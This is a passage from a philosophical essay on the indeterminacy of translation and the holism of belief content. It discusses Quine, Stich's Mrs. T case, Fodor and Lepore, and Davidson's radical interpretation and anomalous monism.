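In 1968 the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that every interesting scientific theory goes beyond its evidence. He argued that this gives linguists no more reason to deny that there are facts about meaning than it gives physicists to deny that there are facts about electrons.

Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the point, because the indeterminacy of translation is *additional* to the problem that physicists face. If we adopt theory A, we hold that space is curved and that anyone who disagrees is mistaken, even if no observation could show him his mistake. But according to Quine, even if we also knew every other truth about nature, including where every particle is at every moment, we could still choose freely whether to translate the foreign physicist as believing A or B. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that the indeterminacy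 "withstands even … the whole truth about nature".

*The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* distinguishes empirical from physical equivalence. Two accounts are empirically equivalent if they are compatible with the same possible evidence, and physically equivalent if they are compatible with the same arrangements of fundamental physical states. Theories A and B are empirically but not physically equivalent, since only B includes the distorting force. Quine claims that two translation manuals can be equivalent in both ways.

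Here Quine needs his physicalism, which he summed up by saying that nothing happens "without some redistribution of microphysical states". If two translation manuals are compatible with exactly the same physical states, then according to physicalism they do not disagree about anything that happens in the world. Without physicalism, Quine could conclude only that we might never know which manual was right.

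Quine's reply explains how meaning *could* be indeterminate in a way that physics is not. To show that it *is*, he has to show that rival translation manuals are physically equivalent. At most, he has shown that they agree about what the speaker would say in response to what the speaker observes. Chomsky can hold that other physical facts are relevant, so against him the reply assumes what it should prove.

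Physicalism will not fill the gap, because Quine's version does not specify in advance which physical facts there are. For him, physics is whatever science identifies the basic states whose rearrangement makes up everything that happens, so if there were immaterial souls, physicists would have to take account of them. We therefore can't settle the matter by checking a finished list of physical facts and finding none about translation. Someone convinced that the foreign physicist believes one theory and not the other can reasonably expect some physical difference to underlie this, even if nobody has found it yet.

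Soames (2012), in *The Place of Quine in Analytic Philosophy*, suspects that the argument also depends on an ambiguity in the word "determine". Quine needs two premises: that the physical facts determine all the facts, and that the physical facts do not determine which translations are correct. Soames doubts that anyone has specified a sense of "determine" in which both are plausible.

If the physical facts determine another fact only when someone could deduce it from them, they plausibly do not determine what a foreigner means. But it is also doubtful that anyone could deduce from a description of particles that a bank has gone bust, so there may be facts that the physical facts do not determine in this sense. If the other facts need only supervene on the physical ones, physicalism is much more plausible. But Quine's second premise then requires that two speakers could be physically alike,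 in physically identical surroundings, and still mean different things. Describing two manuals that both fit one speaker does not show that this is possible.

Robert Kirk argued in 1986 that Quine faces a dilemma. The argument from above is supposed to be independent of the argument about "gavagai", so it can't rely on that argument. Without that support, it depends on what Quine means when he says that a translator can justify her manual only by matching observation sentences. If he means that she has no other evidence, it does not follow that there is no fact about which manual is right. If he means that these matches are the only facts about translation, he has already assumed that nothing fixes the translation of theoretical sentences, and he has no need to mention rival theories in physics.

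Kirk is largely right, though the rival theories do have a role. Without them, only one manual might have matched all the observation sentences, and even a few facts would then have been enough to settle the translation. The rival theories are a reason to think that the translator has a choice, but the conclusion that neither choice is correct also assumes that there are no other relevant facts.

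### Would it help to know everything about the brain?

In *Pursuit of Truth* Quine agreed with critics who said that indeterminacy follows from his behaviourism. He denied that this discredits the thesis, because he thought that linguists, unlike psychologists, have no choice but to be behaviourists. In 1970 he had also claimed that facts about the brain would not help the translator. He said that we may expect a distinct physical mechanism behind every genuinely distinct mental state, but not behind every distinction we can draw in everyday talk about the mind. Soames argues similarly on Quine's behalf that if we can't tell from a man's behaviour that "gavagai" means the same as "rabbit", it is hard to see how learning that certain neurons fire when he says it would help.

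An account of how a speaker thinks might help us choose between two translations, even if a list of his firing neurons might not. Suppose two foreign physicists always make the same predictions but calculate them differently. To work out how long a beam of light will take to cross a region, the first man's brain does a single calculation. The second man's brain calculates the figure that would be right for flat space and then corrects it. An injury that knocked out the correcting stage would make the second man give flat-space answers, but no such injury could do this to the first man. It would be natural to conclude that only the second man thinks of space as flat, even though the two men, when healthy, would answer every question alike.

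Quine could object that we are already interpreting the second man's brain when we say that it produces a figure for flat space, so we have only moved the problem of translation from words to neurons. This objection is serious, but one process has two stages and the other has one however we interpret them, and that difference fits one manual better than the other. So facts about the brain could at least reduce the number of acceptable translations. Quine may be right that some distinctions in everyday talk correspond to no mechanism, but that does not show that the distinction between believing A and believing B is one of them.

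Quine's better reason for ignoring the brain is that language is public. He compares speakers of a language to bushes trimmed to the same shape, though the twigs inside grow quite differently. George's 2004 paper makes a similar point about nerve endings. If meaning depended on anatomy, we could never communicate with creatures whose bodies were very unlike ours, and there must be something wrong with a theory of meaning that rules this out. Quine also raised this problem when he wondered what we would do when we got to Mars.

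This is a good reason to say that the two physicists speak the same language, but a weaker reason to say that they have the same beliefs, since people who speak the same language can reach the same prediction from different beliefs. Quine thought that the question of which theory the foreigner *believes* had no answer.

Behaviourism also makes it difficult to describe the speaker's assent and dissent, which the translator relies on as evidence. George (2014) points out in *Quine's Indeterminacy* that Quine needs assent to be observable, so he cannot define it as inner agreement. At one point he suggested identifying it with activity in the nerve fibres of the muscles, but a translator cannot ordinarily see that. Saying the word for "yes" is not enough either, since an actor can say it on stage without agreeing to anything. If assent means sincerely accepting a sentence, then the translator's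 evidence already includes facts about what the speaker believes.

### What I mean by "rabbit"

John Searle, Simon Blackburn and Hans-Johann Glock objected that people know what they mean without having to observe their own behaviour as a translator would. Quine's thesis seems to conflict with this, because it applies to our own language too. If we have two manuals for a foreign language, we can translate an English sentence into that language with one and back into English with the other. "Space is curved" might then come back as "Space is flat, and a force distorts every rod and ray". But a physicist who says that space is curved surely knows which of these she believes.

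Quine himself says, in a passage that Soames quotes, that we seem to be heading for "the absurd position" that there is no difference between referring to rabbits and referring to rabbit parts, even in our own case. His answer, again, is to take our home language at face value, so that "rabbit" refers to rabbits.

George imagines a man called Smith, who uses English exactly as Quine does. Quine holds that we could correctly take Smith's word "rabbit" to refer to something other than rabbits, but that his own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits. It may look like special pleading to hold both, since there is no relevant difference between the two men.

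George replies that Quine makes one kind of claim about Smith's words and another about his own. When Quine says what Smith's word refers to, he is only pairing Smith's words with his own in a way that fits Smith's behaviour, and many pairings fit. But he does not need a pairing to say what his own word refers to, because anyone at home in a language finds it obvious that "rabbit" refers to rabbits. Quine could move to a new home language and find that his old word "rabbit" can be translated as "cabbage". If someone then asked him what he meant by "cabbage", he would answer that he obviously meant cabbages.

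This shows that Quine does not contradict himself, but it doesn't fully explain how people know what they mean. Someone who speaks no French could learn by heart that the sentence "'Lapin' désigne les lapins" is true, and still have no idea what "lapin" means. So knowing what a word means involves more than being ready to assert a truism about it. Quine would say that she lacks the skill to use "lapin" in other sentences or react to it as French speakers expect. His critics think that a speaker also knows a fact about what she means, which her behaviour may not settle.

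The critics can't prove this just by appealing to their own certainty. A woman who is sure that she means rabbits and not rabbit parts says so in English, and a translator with an unusual manual can translate that remark along with everything else she says. But Quine can't prove the opposite by pointing to the manual unless he has already shown that a translator's evidence includes every fact about what she means.

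### Quine's later concessions

By *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine no longer thought that empirically equivalent theories had to contradict each other, because Davidson had shown him a way to remove any contradiction. Suppose theory A implies a sentence that theory B denies. Since observation does not decide between the theories, the sentence must contain a theoretical word whose use observation does not settle. We can treat that word as two words, one for each theory, and spell them differently. "Space is curved-A" and "Space is not curved-B" do not contradict each other. The theories may still be rivals if one has a term that the other cannot express, such as "centre of space" in Poincaré's example. Quine wavered over whether to call both theories true in such a case, and decided that it was a question of words.

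This causes trouble for his argument from above. If both manuals work for the foreign physicist's whole theory, we can use them to turn theory A into theory B, going from each sentence of A to the foreign sentence it translates, and from there to a sentence of B. But Quine says that when we can convert one theory into another sentence by sentence, we have two ways of expressing the same theory. The translators would then be ascribing one theory to the physicist in different words, much as two maps can measure longitude from different places. Their translations would still conflict in English, since nobody can consistently say both that space is curved and that it is flat. This conflict is enough for indeterminacy as Quine came to define it, but it is less startling than the claim that there is no fact about which of two rival theories the physicist believes.

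Quine also accepted that translation is reasonably determinate for observation sentences, for generalisations built from them of the form "Whenever this, that", and for words such as "and" and "not". Beyond these, he thought of translation manuals as better or worse rather than right or wrong. The "utterly factual" matter, he wrote, is how fluently people converse and how well they negotiate with the help of a manual. He granted Kirk's point that the choice of manual might affect what people later say about one another's beliefs, but held that both manuals fit the existing facts equally well.

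Quine never gave up the contrast between meaning and physics. In physics, he said, we are prepared to believe that there is more to reality than human beings can find out, but he made no such allowance for meaning. He concluded that there are no propositions, in the sense of meanings that a sentence shares with all its correct translations.

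## If a belief depends on all one's other beliefs, do two people ever believe the same thing?

Quine imagined translating a stranger's words and came to doubt that people share meanings. Stich came to a similar doubt by thinking about a woman he calls Mrs. T, who had worked for his family when he was a child (Stich 1983, *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*).

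As a young woman Mrs. T followed politics closely, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her sixties she still often told the story. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. She forgot where she had left her knitting, then how the Senate differs from the House, and eventually who George Washington was. Some weeks before she died, Stich asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she replied, "McKinley was assassinated." But she could not say whether he was alive or dead, or what an assassination was. When Stich asked whether she herself had died, she said she couldn't remember what dying was.

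Stich simplifies the case by supposing that she had lost only memories and could reason as well as ever. He then asks whether, at the end, she believed that McKinley was assassinated. Nearly everyone he asked said no.

That answer conflicts with what Stich calls the narrow causal account of belief, which classifies beliefs by the effects they *would* have in combination with perceptions, desires and other beliefs. Suppose Otto has never heard of Socrates. His belief that all men are mortal has never led him to conclude that Socrates was mortal, but it would if he learned that Socrates was a man, so he can share the belief with a philosopher. By the same test, Mrs. T never lost her belief about McKinley. If someone could have restored her other memories, the state behind her answer would have combined with them as it used to. But we judge that she did lose the belief, so our everyday way of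 classifying beliefs seems to depend on which other beliefs a person actually has.

The same tendency appears in less extreme cases. Stich's eight-year-old son would say that E = mc², but Stich was inclined to think the boy's belief was very different from the one he would express in those words after studying science for another decade or two.

Stich says that the content we ascribe to a belief depends "more or less holistically" on the person's whole network of related beliefs. The case of Mrs. T supports the weaker claim that a belief's content may depend on some of the thinker's other beliefs without depending on all of them. Her belief about McKinley came into doubt when she no longer knew that assassination is a kind of killing and that people who are killed are dead, not when she forgot where her knitting was.

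### Comparing other people with ourselves

In *A Content Theory of Belief*, the next chapter of the book, Stich asks what we are doing when we say what someone believes. He borrows an idea from Davidson, who treated "Galileo said that the earth moves" as a remark followed by a small performance. Someone who says "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury" likewise utters the last four words without asserting them. According to Stich, the speaker is saying that Andrea is in a belief state *similar* to the one that would normally have caused those words if the speaker had said them sincerely.

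Stich thinks we compare beliefs mainly in three respects. The most basic is their causal pattern, meaning how they would interact with perception, inference and action. We also compare the surrounding beliefs, which in Mrs. T's case came to differ greatly from ours. Finally, we compare what the beliefs refer to. Suppose, as Stich does, that the English call "chicory" the vegetable that Americans call "endive", and vice versa. An American and an Englishman, neither of whom has ever seen either vegetable, both refuse a salad and say, "Chicory is bitter." Their beliefs have the same causal pattern and similar surroundings, but concern different plants. Most people Stich asked felt torn, but leaned toward saying that the two men's beliefs differ.

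How much each respect of similarity matters depends on the context. The Soviet Union is more like Canada than Cuba if we have been discussing climate, but more like Cuba if we have been discussing politics. Stich imagines an experiment in which Mrs. T sees her husband apparently receiving electric shocks. Someone tells her that the red button will stop them if McKinley was assassinated, and the green button if he was not. She rushes to push the red button. Stich says it is almost impossible here not to say that she pushed it because she believed that McKinley was assassinated. The story draws our attention to what her state can still cause her to do, rather than to the beliefs she has lost.

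Stich may be right about what we would say, but the experiment does not show that Mrs. T understood the sentence. Someone who had memorized a Hungarian sentence, and accepted it as true without knowing what it meant, could pass a similar test in which a Hungarian examiner labelled each button with a Hungarian sentence. We can explain Mrs. T's choice by saying that she still accepted certain words.

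Stich denies that statements about belief are always vague, even though his account bases them on similarity, which comes in degrees. A gallery visitor who calls two portraits very similar is speaking loosely, but an expert who says the same of a Rembrandt and a forgery after examining both under a microscope is applying a demanding standard. Statements about belief can be equally precise when the context sets such a standard. They remain relative to the speaker's interests and beliefs, because they always compare the believer with the speaker.

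### The syntactic theory of mind

Stich concludes that science should not classify mental states by their content. *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (Stich 2011) describes everyday talk of content as "projective, context sensitive, observer relative, and essentially dramatic". Stich does not deny that such talk is useful, but a psychologist who relies on it will describe the same patient differently as her interests change, and will have trouble describing people who are very unlike her. He imagines future scientists with a theory that nobody alive today understands. We could not say what they believe, because no sentence of ours would express it.

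Stich's alternative, the *syntactic theory of mind*, draws on the view that thinking is a kind of computation. Fodor defends this view in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980). A computer that alphabetizes a list of surnames responds to the letters, not to the people named. On Fodor's view, mental processes similarly respond only to the form of mental representations, not to what they are about. Fodor still wanted psychologists to describe thoughts by their contents, but Stich thought that if content makes no difference to how the process runs, psychologists can leave it out.

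To do so, they would pair brain states with formulas so that the causal relations between the states match the formal relations between the formulas. Suppose we pair one of Mrs. T's states with "A" and another with "If A then B", and together they cause a state that we pair with "B". Suppose also that this third state, given her desire to stop the shocks, makes her push the red button. A psychologist can then predict what she will do without deciding whether the state paired with "A" is really the belief that McKinley was assassinated. According to Stich, a brain state has its syntax because of how it interacts with other states, not because a formula is written in the brain, and it is reasonable to attribute syntax only if doing so captures regularities in those interactions.

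Stich also had an argument for this conclusion that does not rely on Mrs. T or on similarity. In 1978 he proposed the *autonomy principle*, that psychologists should explain behaviour only by properties that supervene on a person's current, internal, physical state. It implies that two people with exactly similar brains and bodies must have the same psychology, even in different surroundings. But Putnam's example of a planet with a different liquid in its rivers suggests that two such people can have different beliefs. If so, belief as we ordinarily understand it has no place in psychology.

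Fodor defended the autonomy principle by arguing that science should classify states by what they have the power to cause. *Staving Off Catastrophe* (Jones, Mulaire and Stich, 1991) discusses a difficulty for this argument. If the liquid on Putnam's planet boils at a different temperature from water, then a man there who says "Water boils at 100 degrees" says something false, while his exact duplicate on Earth says something true in the same words. Their beliefs therefore seem to have different effects. Fodor could reply that we have to compare causal powers in the same surroundings. A man who cannot lift a chair nailed to the floor need not be weaker than a man who lifts a loose one. But whether someone's remark is true depends on his surroundings in a way that his strength does not. Jones and colleagues note that Stich himself no longer found the principle obvious or felt sure that it was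 true.

Even if the principle is true, the everyday concept of belief may satisfy it. Hewson tested people's judgements about when two believers have the same belief and found that the judgements supported a narrow account, contrary to Stich's claim. Stich's informants often felt pulled both ways, so the result may have depended on how the experimenter described the cases.

Egan (1989) objects that syntactic theories capture no psychological generalisations that theories of content miss, and apparently cannot explain many regularities in behaviour that theories of content explain easily. Stich's own examples suggest how this could happen. If a blind woman and a sighted man both learn that there is a cat in the next room, we say that they have the same belief, although very different perceptions could give rise to it. If they are allergic to cats, both will stay out of the room. A psychologist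 who classifies states strictly by their causal pattern may have to state this regularity twice. If she ignores the differences in perception, she is choosing which similarities count to suit her purpose, as we do in everyday talk.

So the relativity of belief ascriptions is not a decisive reason to keep them out of science. Biologists compare skeletons in whatever respects suit their question, and psychologists could specify which respects matter when they compare beliefs. Stich's case is strongest for people so unlike us that no description we could give would fit them. His argument about science does not depend on there being no beliefs at all, a possibility he took seriously but later came to doubt.

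### From Quine to content holism

The usual argument that a belief depends on *all* one's other beliefs starts with Quine's rejection of the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. An analytic truth, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", is supposed to be true purely because of what its words mean. A synthetic truth, such as "Gold is expensive", also depends on how the world is. If this distinction were clear, we could say that thinking about gold requires accepting only the analytic truths about it, perhaps including "Gold is a metal". Two people who accepted those could disagree about everything else and still be thinking about gold.

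In 1951 Quine argued that nobody can draw a principled distinction between statements that are true by definition and other true statements. If we test our beliefs against observation only as a whole, we might give up any of them to save the rest, including some that once seemed true by definition. "Atoms are indivisible" looked like a definition until physicists split the atom.

1. What a person believes about gold depends on at least some of her other beliefs.
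2. There is no principled distinction between the beliefs that matter to this and the beliefs that do not.
3. So what she believes about gold depends on all her other beliefs.

In 1992 Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that the premises are in tension. If a person must hold particular beliefs to think about gold at all, those beliefs look very much like the analytic truths that Quine rejected. Someone persuaded by Quine might therefore conclude that no other belief is essential to thinking about gold.

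Fodor and Lepore also distinguish two claims that are easy to confuse, as Ludwig explains. The first is that to believe that gold is yellow, you must have certain other beliefs. The second is that you must have some other beliefs, no matter which. In the same way, a musician can't play in an orchestra without other players, but she could still play in it if all her colleagues were replaced. If a belief requires others only in this second sense, two people with quite different beliefs could both believe that gold is yellow.

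In any case, the conclusion does not follow. There is no principled line between someone's neighbours and people who live too far away to be neighbours, but that does not make everyone in the country his neighbour. Quine's argument makes it hard to say which beliefs matter, but it doesn't show that they all do. A philosopher who accepts the first premise still needs some account of which ones do.

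### Ninety-five beliefs in common

Suppose nonetheless that content holism is true, and that any difference in a person's beliefs changes the content of them all. Nora and Felix each accept a hundred sentences about gold, and they share ninety-five of them, including "Gold is yellow" and "Gold does not rust". But Felix accepts "Gold conducts electricity", while Nora accepts "Gold does not conduct electricity".

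On this form of holism, Felix and Nora share none of the ninety-five beliefs about gold that they seem to have in common. Their five differences change what each of them means by "gold", and so change the content of the other ninety-five beliefs. They don't really disagree about electricity either, since what Felix affirms is not what Nora denies. If Nora reads a textbook and changes her mind, she will not come to believe what she used to deny, because the change will also alter what she means by "gold".

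Holists often reply that two people's beliefs need only be similar, not exactly the same. Nora's beliefs about gold, for example, seem to be about 95 per cent similar to Felix's. But Fodor and Lepore object that we cannot count shared beliefs if there are none, and that to count beliefs with *similar* contents instead, we must already know how similar those contents are. Counting the sentences that both people accept does not help either, because the men who refused chicory accepted the same sentence but were talking about different plants, and a Frenchman might agree with Nora about everything without accepting any sentence she accepts.

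This is a good objection to the figure of 95 per cent, but not to every measure of similarity. Stich can start with causal patterns, as he says we do in practice. Looking at a wedding ring puts Nora in a state that helps to explain why she would pay a lot for the ring, and Felix has a state that plays much the same role. We can look for the pairing of their states that makes the two patterns fit best overall, as someone might match two street maps labelled in different languages. Researchers measure similarities between neural networks in a broadly comparable way. The comparison needs some fixed points, but these can be wedding rings and payments, which are not contents.

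Measuring how similar two contents are also requires deciding how much weight to give each feature. If perception counts heavily, a blind woman's beliefs about gold will be less like Nora's than if only inference counts. A holist can therefore make sense of similarity between contents, but there may be no single correct figure for how similar they are.

### Sharing beliefs despite differences

The philosopher Henry Jackman argues that holists need not accept the *instability thesis*, his name for the claim that every change in belief changes content. A student's final grade depends on all her quizzes and exams, but it may still be a B if she gets a couple of extra marks on one quiz. Similarly, what Nora means by "gold" might depend on all her beliefs about gold but stay the same when one of them changes.

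To show how this could happen, Jackman uses a version of the principle of charity, on which a word refers to whatever makes the speaker's beliefs true as far as possible. Suppose that 93 of Nora's hundred beliefs are true if her word refers to gold, but only 41 if it refers to iron pyrites, and that Felix's totals are 96 and 44. Both then refer to gold. If Nora changes her mind about electricity and her total for gold rises to 94, her word still refers to gold. Jackman adds that some beliefs count for more than others because they are more central. Someone who regularly calls salamanders "lizards" does not mean "lizard or salamander" by the word, because he also firmly believes that all lizards are reptiles and that he uses the word as zoologists do.

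Charity alone cannot settle what words refer to, because the interpretation on which "Ann" refers to Bob made just as many sentences true as the usual one. Jackman's rule must therefore be supplemented with something like causation or eligibility. This does not affect his main point, which concerns only what "depends on" means. Content holism does not by itself entail that Nora and Felix never share a belief. That conclusion requires a further assumption, for instance that the content of a belief is identical to its entire place in a person's network.

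Fodor rejects holism altogether in favour of *atomism*, the view that a thought could have its content even if the thinker had no other thoughts. As Bilgrami (1998) explains in *Reference and Naturalism*, Fodor holds roughly that a mental representation means *horse* because horses cause it to occur and would do so in other circumstances. Since this connection does not involve any other representation, Nora and Felix can both think about gold as long as gold has the right effect on each of them, whatever else they believe. Fodor needs further conditions to allow for mistakes, since a muddy cow on a dark night may also cause a thought of a horse.

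Bilgrami objects that reference is not enough to explain how people reason. His example is Kripke's Pierre, who hears about London as a child in Paris and says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London without realising that it is the same city, and says "London is not pretty". If content is just reference, Pierre contradicts himself, yet there is nothing wrong with his logic. Fodor replies that Pierre has two mental names for one city, which differ in form but not in content. But someone who has heard of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician may wrongly take them for two men, though he knows only one name. Fodor would have to say that this person has two mental names that merely look alike from outside. Bilgrami points out that our only reason to say so is the way the person draws inferences, which brings back into the theory the connections between thoughts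 that Fodor wanted to keep out.

This seems a strong objection to the claim that reference and form together explain everything, if we identify form without looking at inference, but it is a weak argument for content holism. To explain why Pierre doesn't notice a contradiction, we need to know that he does not connect "Londres" with "London", but not what he thinks about gold.

Michael Devitt defends a middle position he calls *localism*, on which the content of a thought may depend on a few of its connections with others. Localism fits the case of Mrs. T at least as well as holism does, since it explains why forgetting what death is mattered and forgetting her knitting did not. Atomism fits it less well, unless forgetting also breaks the causal connection between the word "assassinated" and assassinations. The localist has to choose which connections matter without relying on analytic truths.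 Devitt thinks we can do this by asking why we ascribe thoughts, which is mainly to explain behaviour and to learn about the world from what other people think. There may be borderline cases, as Mrs. T's gradual decline suggests, but a theory of belief should probably allow for them.

Some philosophers instead divide content in two. *Broad content* determines truth conditions and depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, while *narrow content* depends only on what is inside her. Fodor treated the narrow content of a thought as a function, in the mathematical sense, from surroundings to broad contents. Stich illustrates the distinction with two men who say "Ike was a politician" and associate the same few facts with the name. Tom, a modern American, picked up the name from people talking about Eisenhower. Dick, a Victorian Englishman, picked it up from people talking about Reginald Angell-James.

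| Where the thinker picked up the name "Ike" | What Tom's state would be about there | What Dick's state would be about there |
|---|---|---|
| Modern America | Eisenhower | Eisenhower |
| Victorian England | Angell-James | Angell-James |

The two men's thoughts have different broad contents but, at least as far as these surroundings go, the same narrow content. This lets Fodor accept the autonomy principle and still classify thoughts by a kind of content. Critics complained that nobody can say *what* Tom and Dick both think, since it is neither that Eisenhower was a politician nor that Angell-James was. Jones and colleagues answer by using "believes that [*p*]", with square brackets, for a property shared by everyone who believes that *p* and by all their exact physical duplicates. But they doubt that narrow content is what people ordinarily mean by content, because it is true or false only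 given the thinker's surroundings.

Narrow content deals with people who are alike inside but live in different places, whereas Nora and Felix live in the same place and differ inside. If narrow content depends on a person's whole network of beliefs, the two share broad content but still differ in narrow content. Appealing to narrow content then limits the instability to one kind of content but does not remove it.

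### Definite but rarely shared

Ludwig argues that the extreme form of content holism contradicts itself. He defines it as the view that every thinker has many beliefs, and that the content of each depends on the content of every other, so that none could be what it is unless all the others were. He holds that two beliefs are distinct only if it is possible to have at least one of them without the other. Perhaps nobody can believe that something is a giraffe without believing that it is an animal, but one can believe that something is an animal without believing that it is a giraffe, so these are two beliefs. According to extreme holism, however, nobody can have any of her beliefs without all the others. By Ludwig's test, she therefore has only one belief, which contradicts the holist's claim that every thinker has many.

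A holist could dispute the test, because two things can be distinct even if neither can exist without the other, like the two ends of a stick. But we can tell the ends apart by their location, and Ludwig asks how we would tell the beliefs apart, since we normally do so by their contents. The obvious answer is that they have different causes and effects. Ludwig replies that any account of content in terms of causes and effects has to respect our ordinary way of counting beliefs, which would bring the contradiction back. This reply assumes that our ordinary way of counting cannot be corrected, and a holist who is already revising our ordinary view of shared belief has little reason to accept that. Ludwig himself says that even Stich's remarks do not strictly commit Stich to the extreme view.

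Even if the extreme view were coherent and true, it would not make content indefinite. Nora's belief would have an exact content, but that content would depend so much on the rest of what she thinks that nobody else would ever share it, and she would keep it only until she next learned something. There could then be no psychological laws about people who share a given belief. As Ludwig points out, this would show that we were wrong about what content is, not that there is none.

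Stich's similarity account comes closer to making content indefinite. If describing Mrs. T's beliefs always means comparing her with the speaker, then the question of whether she believes that McKinley was assassinated may have no answer until someone settles which similarities count. Stich says that no *thing* is the content of her belief unless a philosopher stipulates one. But this follows from his view of what we do when we describe beliefs, which a holist need not share. Stich also sees no reason to deny that the future scientists' beliefs have truth conditions, even though nobody could state those conditions in today's English.

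## Can facts about belief and meaning be reduced to physical facts?

Like Stich, Davidson thought that a belief gets its content from its place among the thinker's other attitudes. In *Mental Events* (1970), he used this idea to argue that no strict law connects beliefs with physical states, but he also argued that mental events are physical events. Both arguments depend on his account of how one person finds out what another thinks.

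### Radical interpretation

An interpreter who knows no German meets a man called Karl, who looks out of the window when it rains and says "Es regnet." Davidson assumes that she already knows Karl *holds the sentence true*, which means that he accepts it, whatever it means. She observes, for example, that Karl holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him and not otherwise. From such observations she has to work out both what he means and what he believes, which Davidson called radical interpretation.

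Karl holds the sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes about the weather. If the interpreter knew that the sentence meant that it was raining, she could infer that Karl believed it was raining, and she could likewise infer the meaning from the belief. She knows neither, so she is like someone who has to find a rectangle's length and width knowing only that its area is twelve square metres. The sides could be three and four metres long, or two and six.

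Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that Karl is largely right about what is going on around him and that his beliefs are largely coherent. On that assumption, he believes that it is raining when it plainly is, so she can tentatively conclude that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining. She then checks this against what he says on other days.

She also has to make sense of his other sentences, and this rules out some bad guesses. For example, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is correct to say that "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, since the German sentence is true and grass is green. But the interpreter wants to work out the truth conditions of all Karl's sentences from a limited stock of words. To accept this claim, she would have to take "Schnee" to refer to grass, and she would struggle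 to explain what Karl meant the first time he said that Schnee was falling on the roof.

Davidson argues that the interpreter needs charity to work out what Karl's beliefs are about. If she took nearly all of them to be false, she would lose her reason for thinking that they were about rain or snow at all. Similarly, someone who says that tortoises have feathers, sing at dawn and nest in trees is probably using the word "tortoise" for birds rather than making mistakes about tortoises.

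Charity allows an interpreter to attribute mistakes to a speaker, and sometimes requires it. The aim is to make the speaker intelligible, which is not quite the same as making him right as often as possible. If a neighbour's hose is splashing the window when Karl says "Es regnet", it is better to credit him with an understandable false belief than to take his sentence to mean that water is hitting the window.

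### The woman who calls emeralds "blue"

Sometimes two interpretations make a speaker about equally intelligible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who applies the word "blue" to things most people call green, such as emeralds. An interpreter can suppose she means something unusual by the word, or that she has an unusual opinion about emeralds.

| What she means by "blue" | What she believes about the emerald | "That emerald is blue", as she uses it |
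|---|---|---|
| Green | It is green | True |
| Blue | It is blue | False |

The interpreter can therefore avoid attributing a mistake to the woman by reinterpreting her word, or keep the word's ordinary meaning by attributing a mistaken belief to her. Davidson (2001) gives a real example from his own life in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*. He often disagreed with other people about whether to call something green or blue, and always over roughly the same range of things. He may have been wrong about their colour, or he may have used the words slightly differently. He thought there might be no way to decide, and traced this to Quine's doubts about analytic truth, which leave no clear line between an odd use of "blue" and an odd belief about blue things.

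How plausible this is depends on what else the speaker says. If the woman calls grass, limes and emeralds "blue", and can sort green things from blue ones, we can't plausibly credit her with a lifetime of mistakes about colour. If she misdescribes only emeralds, and has seen them only in a badly printed book, she is wrong about their colour. Davidson's own case is less clear because it concerned only a limited range of objects. On hearing what everyone else says, he might reply "Then I was wrong" or "Then I use the word differently". His reply would be some evidence, but it would also need interpreting, and he might have no view.

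### Celsius and Fahrenheit

Davidson compared rival interpretations to scales of measurement to show that thoughts can be real even if interpretation is indeterminate. If a room is at 20 degrees Celsius, the cellar at 10 and the freezer at −20, their temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68, 50 and −4. Temperature is real even though we can describe it with either set of numbers, and neither set is the one true description.

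On both scales, the room is warmer than the cellar, and the drop from the cellar to the freezer is three times the drop from the room to the cellar (30 degrees against 10 in Celsius, 54 against 18 in Fahrenheit). But the room's temperature is twice the cellar's only in Celsius (20 against 10, compared with 68 against 50 in Fahrenheit), so "The room is twice as warm as the cellar" does not state a fact about temperature. We also have to stick to one scale, because comparing a Celsius figure for the room with a Fahrenheit figure for the cellar gives the wrong answer.

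Davidson holds that we use sentences to keep track of thoughts as we use numbers to keep track of temperatures. When we say that Joan believes that snow is white, we pick out her state of mind with a sentence of our own. That sentence need not be in Joan's mind, just as the number 20 need not be in a room whose temperature is 20 degrees. This view can account for the reinterpretation on which "Rome" refers to an area south of Rome, because every sentence keeps its truth condition and the two interpretations are just different ways of recording it.

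The comparison with temperature scales works less well for blue and green. The woman's remark about the emerald is true on one interpretation and false on the other, whereas whether the milk has frozen doesn't depend on which scale we use. Davidson could reply that the truth of her remark depends on the interpretation, just as whether the room is twice as warm as the cellar depends on the scale. That would save the comparison, but she would then have made a mistake only relative to a way of interpreting her. This is tolerable for a few borderline shades, but if it were true of most of what people say, it would be hard to maintain, as Davidson does, that what we say about other people's beliefs is objectively true or false.

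Davidson admits that the comparison is imperfect in another way. People can agree about the properties of numbers before they measure anything, but they cannot agree about what their sentences mean before they begin to interpret one another, because reaching that agreement already involves interpretation. So the only standard for interpreting people is the one we arrive at by interpreting each other, and he thinks that if our judgements about other minds are not objective, no judgements are. This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants a standard outside all interpretation, but it is less useful against someone who has two interpretations that both meet the standard we have.

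Daniel Dennett, who regards beliefs as patterns that observers find in behaviour, objected that Davidson treated them as too real. He thought two interpretations of the same person could differ so much that they led to different predictions, and still nothing would show which described her real beliefs. Davidson replied that predicting an action from beliefs and desires also requires a theory of how people act on them, so different predictions need not come from conflicting interpretations. That is true, but the emerald case involves conflicting interpretations and no predictions.

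### How a decision could be a physical event

In *Mental Events* Davidson begins with three principles that seem to conflict.

1. Some mental events cause physical events, and some physical events cause mental ones.
2. When one event causes another, a strict law covers them. A strict law is one that holds without exceptions.
3. There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

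Davidson illustrates the first principle with the sinking of the *Bismarck*. Whoever sank the ship saw things, made calculations and reached a decision, and these caused him to move his body. Davidson had argued earlier that we need causes to explain action. Suppose a man moves his hand when he wants to swat a fly, relieve a cramp and greet a friend. Each desire would make sense of the movement, but he may have moved his hand only because of the fly. The natural explanation is that the desire to swat the fly caused the movement and the others did not.

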